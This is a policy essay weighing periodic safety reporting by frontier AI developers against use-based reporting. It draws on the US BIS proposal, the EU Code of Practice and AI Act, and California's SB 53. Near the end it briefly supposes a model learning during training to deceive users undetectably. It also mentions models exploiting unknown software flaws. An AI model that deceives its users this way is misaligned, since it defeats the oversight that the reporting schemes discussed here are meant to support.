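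The Center also asked the bureau to adjust the duties for open-source models. The bureau planned to ask who owned and held a model's weights, but a collaborative project may have many informal contributors in several countries and no clear owner. Nobody can list the holders once anyone can download the weights. However, passing 10^26 operations takes enormous computing resources, so the developer would probably be a company that could answer the bureau's other questions. Changing the question about weights would therefore solve most of the problem.

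### Frequency, workload, secrecy and outdated questions

CCIA and the Chamber complained that the bureau had not justified quarterly reports. The bureau had explained why it wanted timely information on a regular timetable, but its reasons applied equally well to other intervals. Since each notification covered six months of plans, filings in April and October alone would span the whole year. The July and January filings would mainly catch plans that companies had made or changed in between. If a company decided in May to start a two-month training run in June, the bureau would learn of the run in July under the quarterly schedule, while it was still under way, rather than in October under a half-yearly schedule, after it had finished.

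This is a real advantage, though possibly a small one, since companies tend to plan runs of this size well ahead. Yearly filings would be harder to defend, because half of each year would fall outside the planning window unless the bureau also lengthened it. The associations also did not show that filing every six or twelve months would be frequent enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that supported the reports, made a more principled suggestion in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It proposed basing the frequency on the typical length of large training runs and requiring extra reports on significant unexpected developments.

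Some critics also argue that routine filings could overwhelm the agency that receives them. CCIA warned that the bureau would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the information less valuable. With 15 companies, the bureau would receive at most 60 notifications a year, followed by up to 60 sets of answers. A small team of specialists could probably read that many, at little more than one set a week, although a government may struggle to hire them.

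Better evidence for this worry comes from Brussels. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter published a statement with the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator in that position could easily spend its best people's time on routine filings and miss something more important. The drafters, however, wanted to solve this by expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, with a separate team to watch the frontier.

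The critics also worried about putting many companies' secrets in one place. The bureau's files would have described how each leading American developer protected its model weights and what dangerous abilities its testers had found. The bureau promised to keep this information confidential under the Defense Production Act, but it planned to receive the notifications by email. SIIA pointed out that companies often email an encrypted attachment and then send the password in a second email, so an intruder with access to the inbox would have both. It wanted an isolated system with strict access controls, and SIIA and CCIA asked the bureau to collect no more than it needed.

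These are sensible precautions, but they have little to do with how often companies report. An intruder who copied the bureau's files would get most of the same secrets whether companies had filed once or four times that year. The risk depends much more on what information the bureau collects, how long it keeps it and how well it protects it.

Finally, the questions may go out of date. SIIA noted that the survey collected scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It called the benchmarks imperfect proxies that companies could game, and expected the field to move on to others. Tests for dangerous capabilities were also at an early stage. SIIA also thought some questions were misconceived. For example, they focused on whether a developer would pause its work, when it was often more useful to ask whether the developer had adopted the right safeguards.

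A company that has to answer outdated questions every quarter keeps spending time on information nobody can use. But the bureau would have sent its questions separately after each notification, so it could have changed them without amending the regulation. CCIA and SIIA wanted the bureau to consult the industry before revising the questions, and CCIA asked for adequate time to consult. Consultation would probably have produced better questions, but it would also have slowed revisions.

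### The European version

Developers made a similar case while independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a developer would have reassessed the risks of a model in use at least every six months, aiming each time to repeat all the tests relevant to the highest level of risk and half of those relevant to lower levels. The detail of its reports would also have depended on the risk, and it could have justified a shorter report by arguing that its model was well behind the state of the art and much like others already on the European market. The amount of work therefore varied with the risk, but the six-month limit applied to every covered model in use.

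In a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers criticised the "scale, cadence, and redundancy" of the documents and reports, especially as more models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. They wanted developers to repeat tests after a material change rather than at "arbitrary" intervals, and to check once a year instead of twice whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

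Their most important argument was that six-monthly testing would take safety staff away from more useful work. This is plausible, because few people can test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the same people would have to repeat old tests and develop new ones. The argument applies less to the American proposal, because the bureau asked for the results of tests that companies had already run, which would have meant less extra work for safety staff.

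The drafters also anticipated a drawback of waiting for a material change. They gave several reasons for regular reassessment, including incidents and advances in the science of testing. A developer that reassessed its model only after altering it would miss any previously unnoticed ability that better tests could reveal in the unchanged model.

Some of the providers' requests concerned content as well as frequency. For the Code's technical documentation, they suggested replacing the description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model". An official could learn very little about risk from such a statement, however often providers submitted it. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of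 lobbying to weaken the Code and of enjoying structural advantages in the process. The companies know best how much work the reports take, but they also have an interest in giving a high estimate.

The first draft would have required a developer's report to match the internal document the developer used to decide on a release. Some respondents feared that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters therefore removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision. Discouraging such research would be a more serious harm than the time spent on paperwork.

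The final Code addressed much of the providers' complaint about frequency. It kept the six-month interval for updates to model reports, but only for a developer's most capable models and with the exceptions described earlier. It also clarified that developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. The exception for models at least as safe as one already assessed matters most to companies that release several versions together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has very little extra to do for the smaller two. The Code also requires an update, whatever the date, when new testing methods undermine the developer's case that the risk is acceptable.

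In March 2025, BDI, the main federation of German industry, called the draft code's reporting burdens demanding and costly in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final version as simpler than the early drafts but still wanted much less bureaucracy and clearer testing duties.

The drafters supplied the best support for the claim that a single threshold covers very different models. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that it would cover only about five to 15 companies. But they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates of hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider other criteria or let developers quickly contest their classification. The complaint that one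 threshold treats dangerous and harmless models alike hardly applied to the American threshold of 10^26 in 2024, which the bureau said exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The complaint becomes stronger as the technology advances, if lawmakers leave the threshold where it is.

### Developers' positions in 2025 and 2026

The largest American developers have since moved towards supporting regulation, including some duties heavier than a quarterly report. OpenAI's main concern in 2025 was duplication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that the company urged Governor Newsom to harmonise California's rules with federal and global ones, and warned against a patchwork of state requirements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies were still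 asking for a single federal rule on transparency in April 2026.

By 2026 OpenAI was calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", with common testing requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also urged other states to align with California, New York and Illinois on published risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The laws in all three states include a quarterly report, so OpenAI was recommending laws that contain one, although this is not quite the same as endorsing the report itself. The company also backed four further California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

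In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's federal plan, compares Anthropic's proposal to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's plan did not give evaluators that power.

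A company that would let the government stop a release can hardly argue that a short quarterly summary is too heavy a burden, but it can still argue that the summary has little value and that officials should concentrate on tests and incidents. The large developers' support doesn't show that the duties would suit everyone, since smaller competitors can't handle compliance work as easily.

### Reporting, frequency or uniform treatment

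The critics often present their objections together, but the objections call for different changes. Someone who thinks the government has no use for the information should oppose the reports at any frequency, but none of the four groups took that position in 2024. CCIA said it supported the bureau's efforts to make sure models were safe and reliable, and the Chamber was willing to accept yearly reports containing highly sensitive information.

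If the reports are useful but come too often, the remedy is a longer interval or a shorter form. The bureau already intended to allow shorter reports in some cases, which was part of what CCIA was asking for. Companies that had answered the bureau's January 2024 survey would not have had to repeat their answers, and a company with no additions, updates or changes since its last report could send "a simple notification to that effect".

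The bureau had left some doubt, however. It promised a simple notification in the explanatory notes, but the timing rules in the draft regulation provided a short form only for companies with no covered activities. Those activities included "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, and it was unclear whether that covered continuing to run one. CCIA, the Chamber and SIIA all asked what a company should do about a model or cluster it had already reported. The bureau could have settled the question with a sentence in the final rule.

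A longer reporting interval would still treat all developers alike. If every developer reported once a year, the developer of a fairly harmless model would still file a report that nobody needed, and the developer of the most dangerous model would report too seldom. The argument from unequal risk supports fewer reports from the first developer and perhaps more from the second. The trade associations asked for the same reduction for everyone, which follows from the burden of reporting but gets little support from the differences in risk between models.

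The argument from unequal risk also applies less to the laws now in force than to the 2024 proposal. The European Code's exceptions spare developers some updates that would add little. In California, a large developer with a low-risk model could use the "reasonable schedule" clause to report less often. The developer of a high-risk model could use it too, because the statute does not tie the schedule to risk.

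## The case for regular reports from every frontier developer

Supporters of regular reports see them as the way to find out how much regulation a model needs, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. They can agree with critics that a safe developer should report less than a dangerous one, but officials first have to know which developers are safe.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one new frontier model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model causes $500 million of damage unless the government orders a safeguard that costs $100 million. If officials can't tell which models are dangerous, they do better to order no safeguards, because the damage averages $50 million per model, while a safeguard for every model would cost $100 million each. If reports showed exactly which models were dangerous, officials would order the safeguard only for those, at an average cost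 of $10 million per model. The information would therefore be worth $40 million per model.

Information can also make regulation lighter. If three models in ten were dangerous, officials who had no reports would order the safeguard for all of them, because the average damage without it would be $150 million. Accurate reports would spare seven developers in ten the cost of the safeguard.

This reasoning supports finding out once, but it doesn't yet explain why developers should report every quarter or why officials should rely on what developers tell them.

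### What developers know

A developer knows what it plans to train next, how its models performed in tests for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards failed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, described an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Their example was the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from within the industry. They wanted developers to report near misses and anticipated risks as well as actual harm, because public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened.

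Governor Newsom requested a study of frontier AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) measures developers' lack of transparency with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what 14 major developers disclosed in 2024. Their average scores for openness were 47% on risks, 31% on efforts to reduce them, and 15% on their models' effects on society.

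Bommasani and colleagues also drew on the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. The United States did not require warnings on cigarette packs until 1966. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

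The California group did not claim that AI companies have the same motives, and some commenters on its draft objected that AI developers are much more open. There is good evidence of this openness. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

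But a company can stop making voluntary disclosures. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in 2025 that competitive pressure was already making some developers less open. It expected the temptation to disclose less to grow as models became more capable, since delaying a release would cost more revenue and the company would have more alarming abilities to disclose.

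The historical cases are better evidence for verifying reports than for requiring them regularly. If a tobacco company had been required to send the government quarterly reports in 1955, it would probably have used them to repeat the doubts it was already paying to spread about whether smoking causes cancer.

### Why a fixed date

Officials could also get information on request or after an incident. One argument for a schedule is that companies use their own judgment to decide which events they must report. With a fixed date, a company has to make a statement whether or not it thinks an event qualifies, and officials can hold it to that statement later.

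Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse events in medicine, such as reactions to vaccines, even when reporting is compulsory. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, they also warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

A fixed reporting date removes less discretion than supporters sometimes suggest. It determines when a company must report, but the company still chooses what to test and how to describe the results, as it does for California's quarterly summaries.

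The Center for Democracy & Technology gave a better reason for a schedule in its comments on the draft California report. Developers increasingly release frequent small updates to existing models. No single update may justify a new safety report, but together they can change a model's abilities and risks considerably. If a law required a report whenever an update raised a model's score on a cyberattack test by 10%, six updates that each raised it by 4% would raise it by about 27% in total without triggering a report. The group suggested that developers update their transparency reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases.

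Lawmakers could solve this problem without requiring regular reports by having developers compare each update with the last version they reported. In the example, the third update would then trigger a report. But the developer would have to run the test after every update to know whether a report was due, and for a company that updates its models every few weeks, a quarterly test and report could be less work.

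Repeated reports also show trends. Developers met an average of 37 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. A government could track a dangerous ability in the same way if developers kept at least some tests unchanged. This is difficult because models quickly outgrow tests. Once a model scores 95%, the next quarter's result can't show much further progress.

### What supporters asked for in 2024

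AI safety groups also commented on the Commerce Department's proposal in October 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, called the proposal valuable because it would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and computing clusters (*Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2024).

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the quarterly schedule and agreed that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing a large model or running a cluster. That comparison shows that developers can afford the reports, but not that the reports are proportionate. A $1 million report would add little to the cost of a $500 million training run, but it would still be a waste of money if nobody learned anything from it.

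Several groups thought quarterly reports were too slow on their own. An advance made on a random day would come, on average, more than six weeks before the next quarterly date. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), Chaudhry (2024) asked for notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery. Palisade Research, another non-profit, wanted notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent implications for national defence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was also worried about sudden breakthroughs. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended, much as MIRI did, that the bureau request extra reports between the quarterly dates.

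These requests amount to a partial concession to the critics. If urgent news arrives in event-triggered reports, the quarterly report mainly supplies the background that officials need to understand it. Chaudhry argued that news of one quarter's activities has limited use without knowledge of the company's existing safeguards. FLI therefore wanted the first report to cover everything up to that date, and later reports to describe what had changed.

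FLI also wanted developers to hand over the raw results of red-team tests, including results that testers had set aside as anomalies, with an anonymous profile of each tester's expertise and financial ties. For example, suppose ten testers rate from 1 to 10 how much a model helped them plan a biological attack. Nine generalists give it a 1, and a virologist who knew what to ask gives it a 9. The average is a reassuring 1.8, but an official should pay most attention to the virologist's rating.

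Palisade wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous abilities. It also proposed that officials interview employees from several teams every quarter. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and employees may mention worries that a form doesn't cover.

FLI, IAPS and Palisade wanted a way for employees to contact the bureau directly. Chaudhry pointed out that a company's report can mislead without anyone lying, because researchers may reasonably disagree about a result and the company may prefer the interpretation that suits its plans. Palisade asked that companies confirm in their reports that staff knew about the channel and that non-disclosure agreements would not stop them from using it. IAPS wanted a voluntary channel that was open to third parties as well.

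### "Trust but verify"

The California report calls this approach "trust but verify". Developers understand their technology best, so the government relies on them to explain the risks and how they are addressing those risks. Independent reviewers then check the explanation.

The argument starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for good evidence, it may be unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it. A California State Assembly committee analysis cites the dilemma in response to critics who think the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation.

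Reporting partly solves this problem because it produces evidence without restricting what companies may build. Bommasani and colleagues argued that it should also be fairly cheap, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. It also appeals to some people who dislike heavier regulation. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for choosing disclosure and incident reports over rigid technical requirements and approval before release.

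A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law. Ziosi and colleagues argue that evidence has become more urgent because some once-hypothetical risks are now documented, such as models exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They call the law a critical first step and want California to go further by strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

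The two reports are not independent endorsements. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. He has since joined Anthropic.

The evidence dilemma is a good argument for some form of reporting, but not for a fixed timetable. The California report recommended no interval for developers' disclosures. It also listed as an advantage of incident reporting that companies bear a cost only when an incident occurs. Critics of periodic reports like incident reporting for the same reason.

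The dilemma also applies to reporting rules. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices tend to last, citing the internet's original security weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first implementation decisions to shape for years how the state manages AI risk. A badly designed report could therefore stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply.

SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for future policy, but its quarterly summaries are less suited to that purpose than the rest of the law. They are confidential, so few people outside the companies and California's Office of Emergency Services may ever read them.

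### Whether officials can use the reports

In the opening example, information was worth $40 million per model only because officials could order a safeguard. It would be worth nothing to them if they lacked that power or could not recognise a dangerous model from its report.

Kolt and colleagues wrote that a government recipient must be able to protect and understand the information, and must have the resources, legal authority and independence to respond. They called this a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop, and suggested that any reporting law should fund it. The Center for AI Policy also thought the reports would need adequate resources, and proposed regular meetings between the bureau and the Defense Department's AI office. IAPS suggested that the bureau sort the reports and pass them to whichever bodies could use them. Palisade's proposed summary form would have helped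 officials without technical training.

Supporters thus argue that if regulators lack the capacity to assess reports, governments should build it. This is reasonable if legislatures provide the money. But a legislature can require reports at almost no cost to its own budget and put off hiring staff, so developers might spend years writing reports for an office that cannot assess them.

Reports can also be useful without leading to intervention against a particular model. A legislator who learns from several companies' reports that a safeguard usually fails can write a better law, even if the office that received the reports had no power to act. The reports have to reach legislators in some form, and yearly reports might be frequent enough for this purpose.

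### Reports that flatter their authors

A developer that writes its own report has an interest in making it reassuring. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a summary rating a model's risk as "low" or "medium" has little value on its own, because outsiders can't tell how good the tests were. Even an honest developer's tests may be unreliable. The group noted that when independent evaluators tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics benchmark, their results differed substantially from OpenAI's own.

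An incomplete report can still be useful. In the opening example, reports that revealed only half of the dangerous models would be worth $20 million per model. But reports can do harm if officials trust them too much. Suppose again that three models in ten are dangerous, and that cautious officials would therefore order the safeguard for every model, at $100 million each. If reports revealed only a third of the dangerous models and officials exempted all the others, the average cost would rise to $110 million per model.

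Supporters propose several remedies for misreporting. Kolt and colleagues suggested penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, auditors approved by the regulator, and protection for developers from legal liability that might arise from an honest report. FLI wanted a register of large collections of AI chips, so that officials could compare a developer's account of its training with records from chip-makers and data centres. The register would help reveal an undeclared training run, but it would not show whether a developer had played down a dangerous test result.

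Some of these remedies are already law in California. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception, and protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. However, late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee outside that group would take a greater personal risk by reporting a misleading summary.

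Independent checks would help more, but they are still developing. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

A short summary takes little work to produce, but officials have little reason to trust it. Raw data, staff interviews, chip records and audits would make it more trustworthy, but each adds work for somebody, and that work has to be counted when judging whether reporting is proportionate. Supporters can't fairly claim both the light workload of the summary and the reliability of the full system.

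### When the reporting should stop

If not knowing a model's risk is enough to justify a report, officials could demand reports on almost any model for as long as they remained unsure. Supporters narrow the range of models by covering only frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues thought training compute could serve as an easily applied initial filter for deciding who deserves closer attention, although they advised against using it alone. The Center for AI Policy also supported compute as an interim threshold that would change over time.

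Supporters say much less about when a covered developer could stop reporting. The 2024 proposal would have released a company after seven quarters with no relevant activity, regardless of its models' risk. The main recommendations from FLI, IAPS and Palisade would all have added to the duties. MIRI's proposal to match the reporting schedule to the length of training runs could have meant fewer reports, but the reduction would not have depended on showing that a model was safe. Bommasani and colleagues came closest to a real stopping rule, suggesting that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results.

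The supporters' argument implies that a report is worth requiring only while it might change what officials do. Suppose a developer's first report shows that its model is harmless, and each further report costs $250,000. With the figures from the opening example, discovering that the model has since become dangerous would save $400 million, the damage avoided minus the cost of the safeguard. Another report would then be worthwhile only if the chance that the model had become dangerous since the last one were above one in 1,600. Officials would have to estimate that chance largely from the developer's earlier reports, and a developer that wanted to stop reporting would have a strong incentive to make those reports reassuring.

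## The case for reporting on high-risk uses instead of models

A developer can test a model's abilities, but the hospital, bank or shop that uses the model sees how it affects people. Some critics of model-based rules therefore want governments to focus on high-risk uses. Any reports would then come mainly from the organisations that use models in those ways.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one case in 100. If a shop uses it to answer 10,000 questions about refunds, 100 customers get a wrong answer, and most can complain and have it corrected. If a hospital uses it to rank 10,000 emergency patients, 100 end up in the wrong place in the queue, and some may die. A report on the model would give the same error rate for both. The hospital could report who checks the ranking and what staff do when it is wrong, which matters more to an official judging the danger.

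Use-based reports also suit risks that officials can track by counting incidents. Mistakes in hospitals, for example, are common enough for records to show a pattern, while catastrophes are too rare. Under this approach, nobody has to write a report about a model that people use only for harmless tasks.

### Penalties or reports

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, is a prominent advocate of regulating uses. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. Part of their argument is constitutional. American courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, and a state rule about how companies develop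 models affects developers across the country.

They also argued that paperwork favours large companies, citing a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones. They worried that a small developer forced to assess catastrophic risks would neglect routine safety problems that affect more people. New York's final law largely avoids the problem for small companies by reserving its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

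Perault and Ramaswamy's example of a good state law was a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. They did not ask deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to file reports, and they objected to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which imposes procedures on both developers and deployers. Regulating uses can therefore mean punishing harm after it happens, with no regular reports from anyone, or requiring reports from people who use AI in dangerous settings. The first approach is much cheaper but gives officials no warning.

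Some writers who reject use-based rules for frontier AI also think that safety depends on the setting. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". They argued that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it. However, they drew a different conclusion from this about who should report than supporters of use-based rules do.

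### How the EU's high-risk list works

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as certain medical devices. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, a list that covers eight areas:

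- biometrics, such as facial recognition;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and training;
- employment;
- essential services and benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

Only specific uses within each area count. In education, for example, the list includes software that marks students' work.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to delay them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the Annex III date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in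 any case.

The delay occurred partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, when the Commission could already enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Writing rules for uses in eight areas and many kinds of product has taken longer than writing rules for a few developers.

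#### Who decides that a use is high-risk

The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, is the first to decide whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tell providers to consider the system's intended purpose, as described in its instructions, contracts and advertising. National authorities supervise the decision. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list if it does not profile people and, for example, does only a narrow or preparatory task.

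Self-classification is weak because a provider can avoid a lot of work by understating its product's intended uses. The draft guidelines are meant to limit this by counting a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

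#### Who files, and what the filings contain

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check it against the Act's requirements and register it. The provider must then report any serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns.

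Deployers have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and report the danger.

Some deployers must also assess how an Annex III system could affect people's rights before first using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score individuals' credit or price their life and health insurance. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what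 harm they might suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the national authority on a standard form and updates the assessment when the details change. The Commission is still drafting the form and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

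Almost all of these filings follow an event, such as a first use or an accident. The main exception is for systems that identify people from recorded footage or other stored biometric data, whose deployers must report on their use every year but can cover several deployments in one report. Even a law built around uses therefore sets fixed reporting dates only where legislators were especially worried.

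### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model, and three organisations in the EU use it after the high-risk rules take effect.

A software company builds the model into a tool for a public hospital's emergency department. If the tool makes clinical assessments, it may count as a medical device and fall under the product rules, which start in August 2028. If it only decides the order in which staff see patients, it falls under Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives such a triage tool as an example of a high-risk system.

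In the Annex III case, the software company registers the tool and the hospital sends its impact assessment to the authority. If a patient dies because the tool ranked her too low, the hospital tells the software company first and then the authority, and the company must also report the death. The model's developer must agree in writing to give the software company the information it needs to comply. The high-risk rules do not require the developer to report on the tool, although the developer might have to report the death under the separate rules for models. If the hospital had instead set up an ordinary chatbot to rank patients, it would have become the provider and taken on the provider's duties too.

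A bank uses the same model in a customer chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required disclosure when people are dealing with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The bank therefore has to notify its customers, but nobody has to send the authorities a report, even if the chatbot explains the bank's loan application form. But if the bank had the chatbot assess whether applicants could repay a loan, the use would be high-risk and the bank would have to submit an impact assessment.

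A university laboratory uses the model as a research assistant to plan experiments on viruses. Biology research is not one of the eight areas, so neither the laboratory nor its software supplier has to file anything under Annex III. Yet help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers that the laws on frontier models address. In this example, only the developer would report on that danger, in its model report under the Code of Practice.

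This gap exists because most of the uses the EU chose to list in Annex III involve a decision about a particular person, such as a job applicant or an asylum seeker. Legislators could write another list for uses that might contribute to mass casualties, such as virus research. Honest laboratories could then describe their safeguards, but a researcher who wanted to build a weapon would not disclose that goal.

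The developer may also sell the model as a general assistant. If it advertises the assistant for every purpose, the draft guidelines would treat the assistant as high-risk and the developer as its provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it receives the incident reports. For some of the most popular chatbots, the same companies would therefore send reports on both uses and models to the same office.

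### Uses that no deployer would report

When a developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software, no outside deployer can file a report. Supporters of use-based rules can reply that the developer is then the deployer, and that legislators could add this work to the list of high-risk uses. California's quarterly summary of internal-use risks already resembles the report this would require. The reply is sound, but it means frontier developers would again have to report regularly, which many supporters of use-based rules hoped to avoid.

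Criminals will not file reports on how they use AI. Supporters of use-based reporting can answer that no reporting system depends on criminals confessing, and that much of what criminals do with AI, such as identity fraud, is already illegal. Prosecution can deter some fraudsters, and victims sometimes get their money back, but prosecution offers much less protection against someone willing to kill thousands of people. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can look for signs of such a plan and report them, but one that lets people download its model usually can't see what they do with it.

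The strongest objection to use-based reporting for frontier models is that a dangerous ability can surface in any use. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a model could develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. A hospital that can check whether a tool ranks patients sensibly still can't check whether the underlying model would behave differently with access to the hospital's payment system.

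Deployers' reports could still help reveal such a flaw. Suppose 5,000 organisations use the same model, and the flaw gives each of them a one in 500 chance of a serious failure in a year. About ten organisations would have a failure, and each would see what looked like an isolated accident. An official who received all ten reports, and knew which model was involved, might find the common cause, even if the developer's tests before release had never triggered it. In the EU, this would depend on national authorities comparing reports from different countries and industries. The discovery would also come after ten serious failures, which is too late if one failure could be a catastrophe.

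In practice, the Commission has asked developers for this kind of information. Uuk recounts that after safety incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic made headlines in 2026, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

### Many small filers

Use-based reporting can also mean far more reports, because almost any organisation can use a model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. If ten developers each spent $1 million a year on reports, they would spend $10 million in total, compared with $100 million for 50,000 deployers spending $2,000 each.

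Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It exempted small businesses that merely used AI, but it defined a decision so broadly that a larger employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. They feared that such duties would discourage companies from adopting AI, or leave every decision about it to senior managers.

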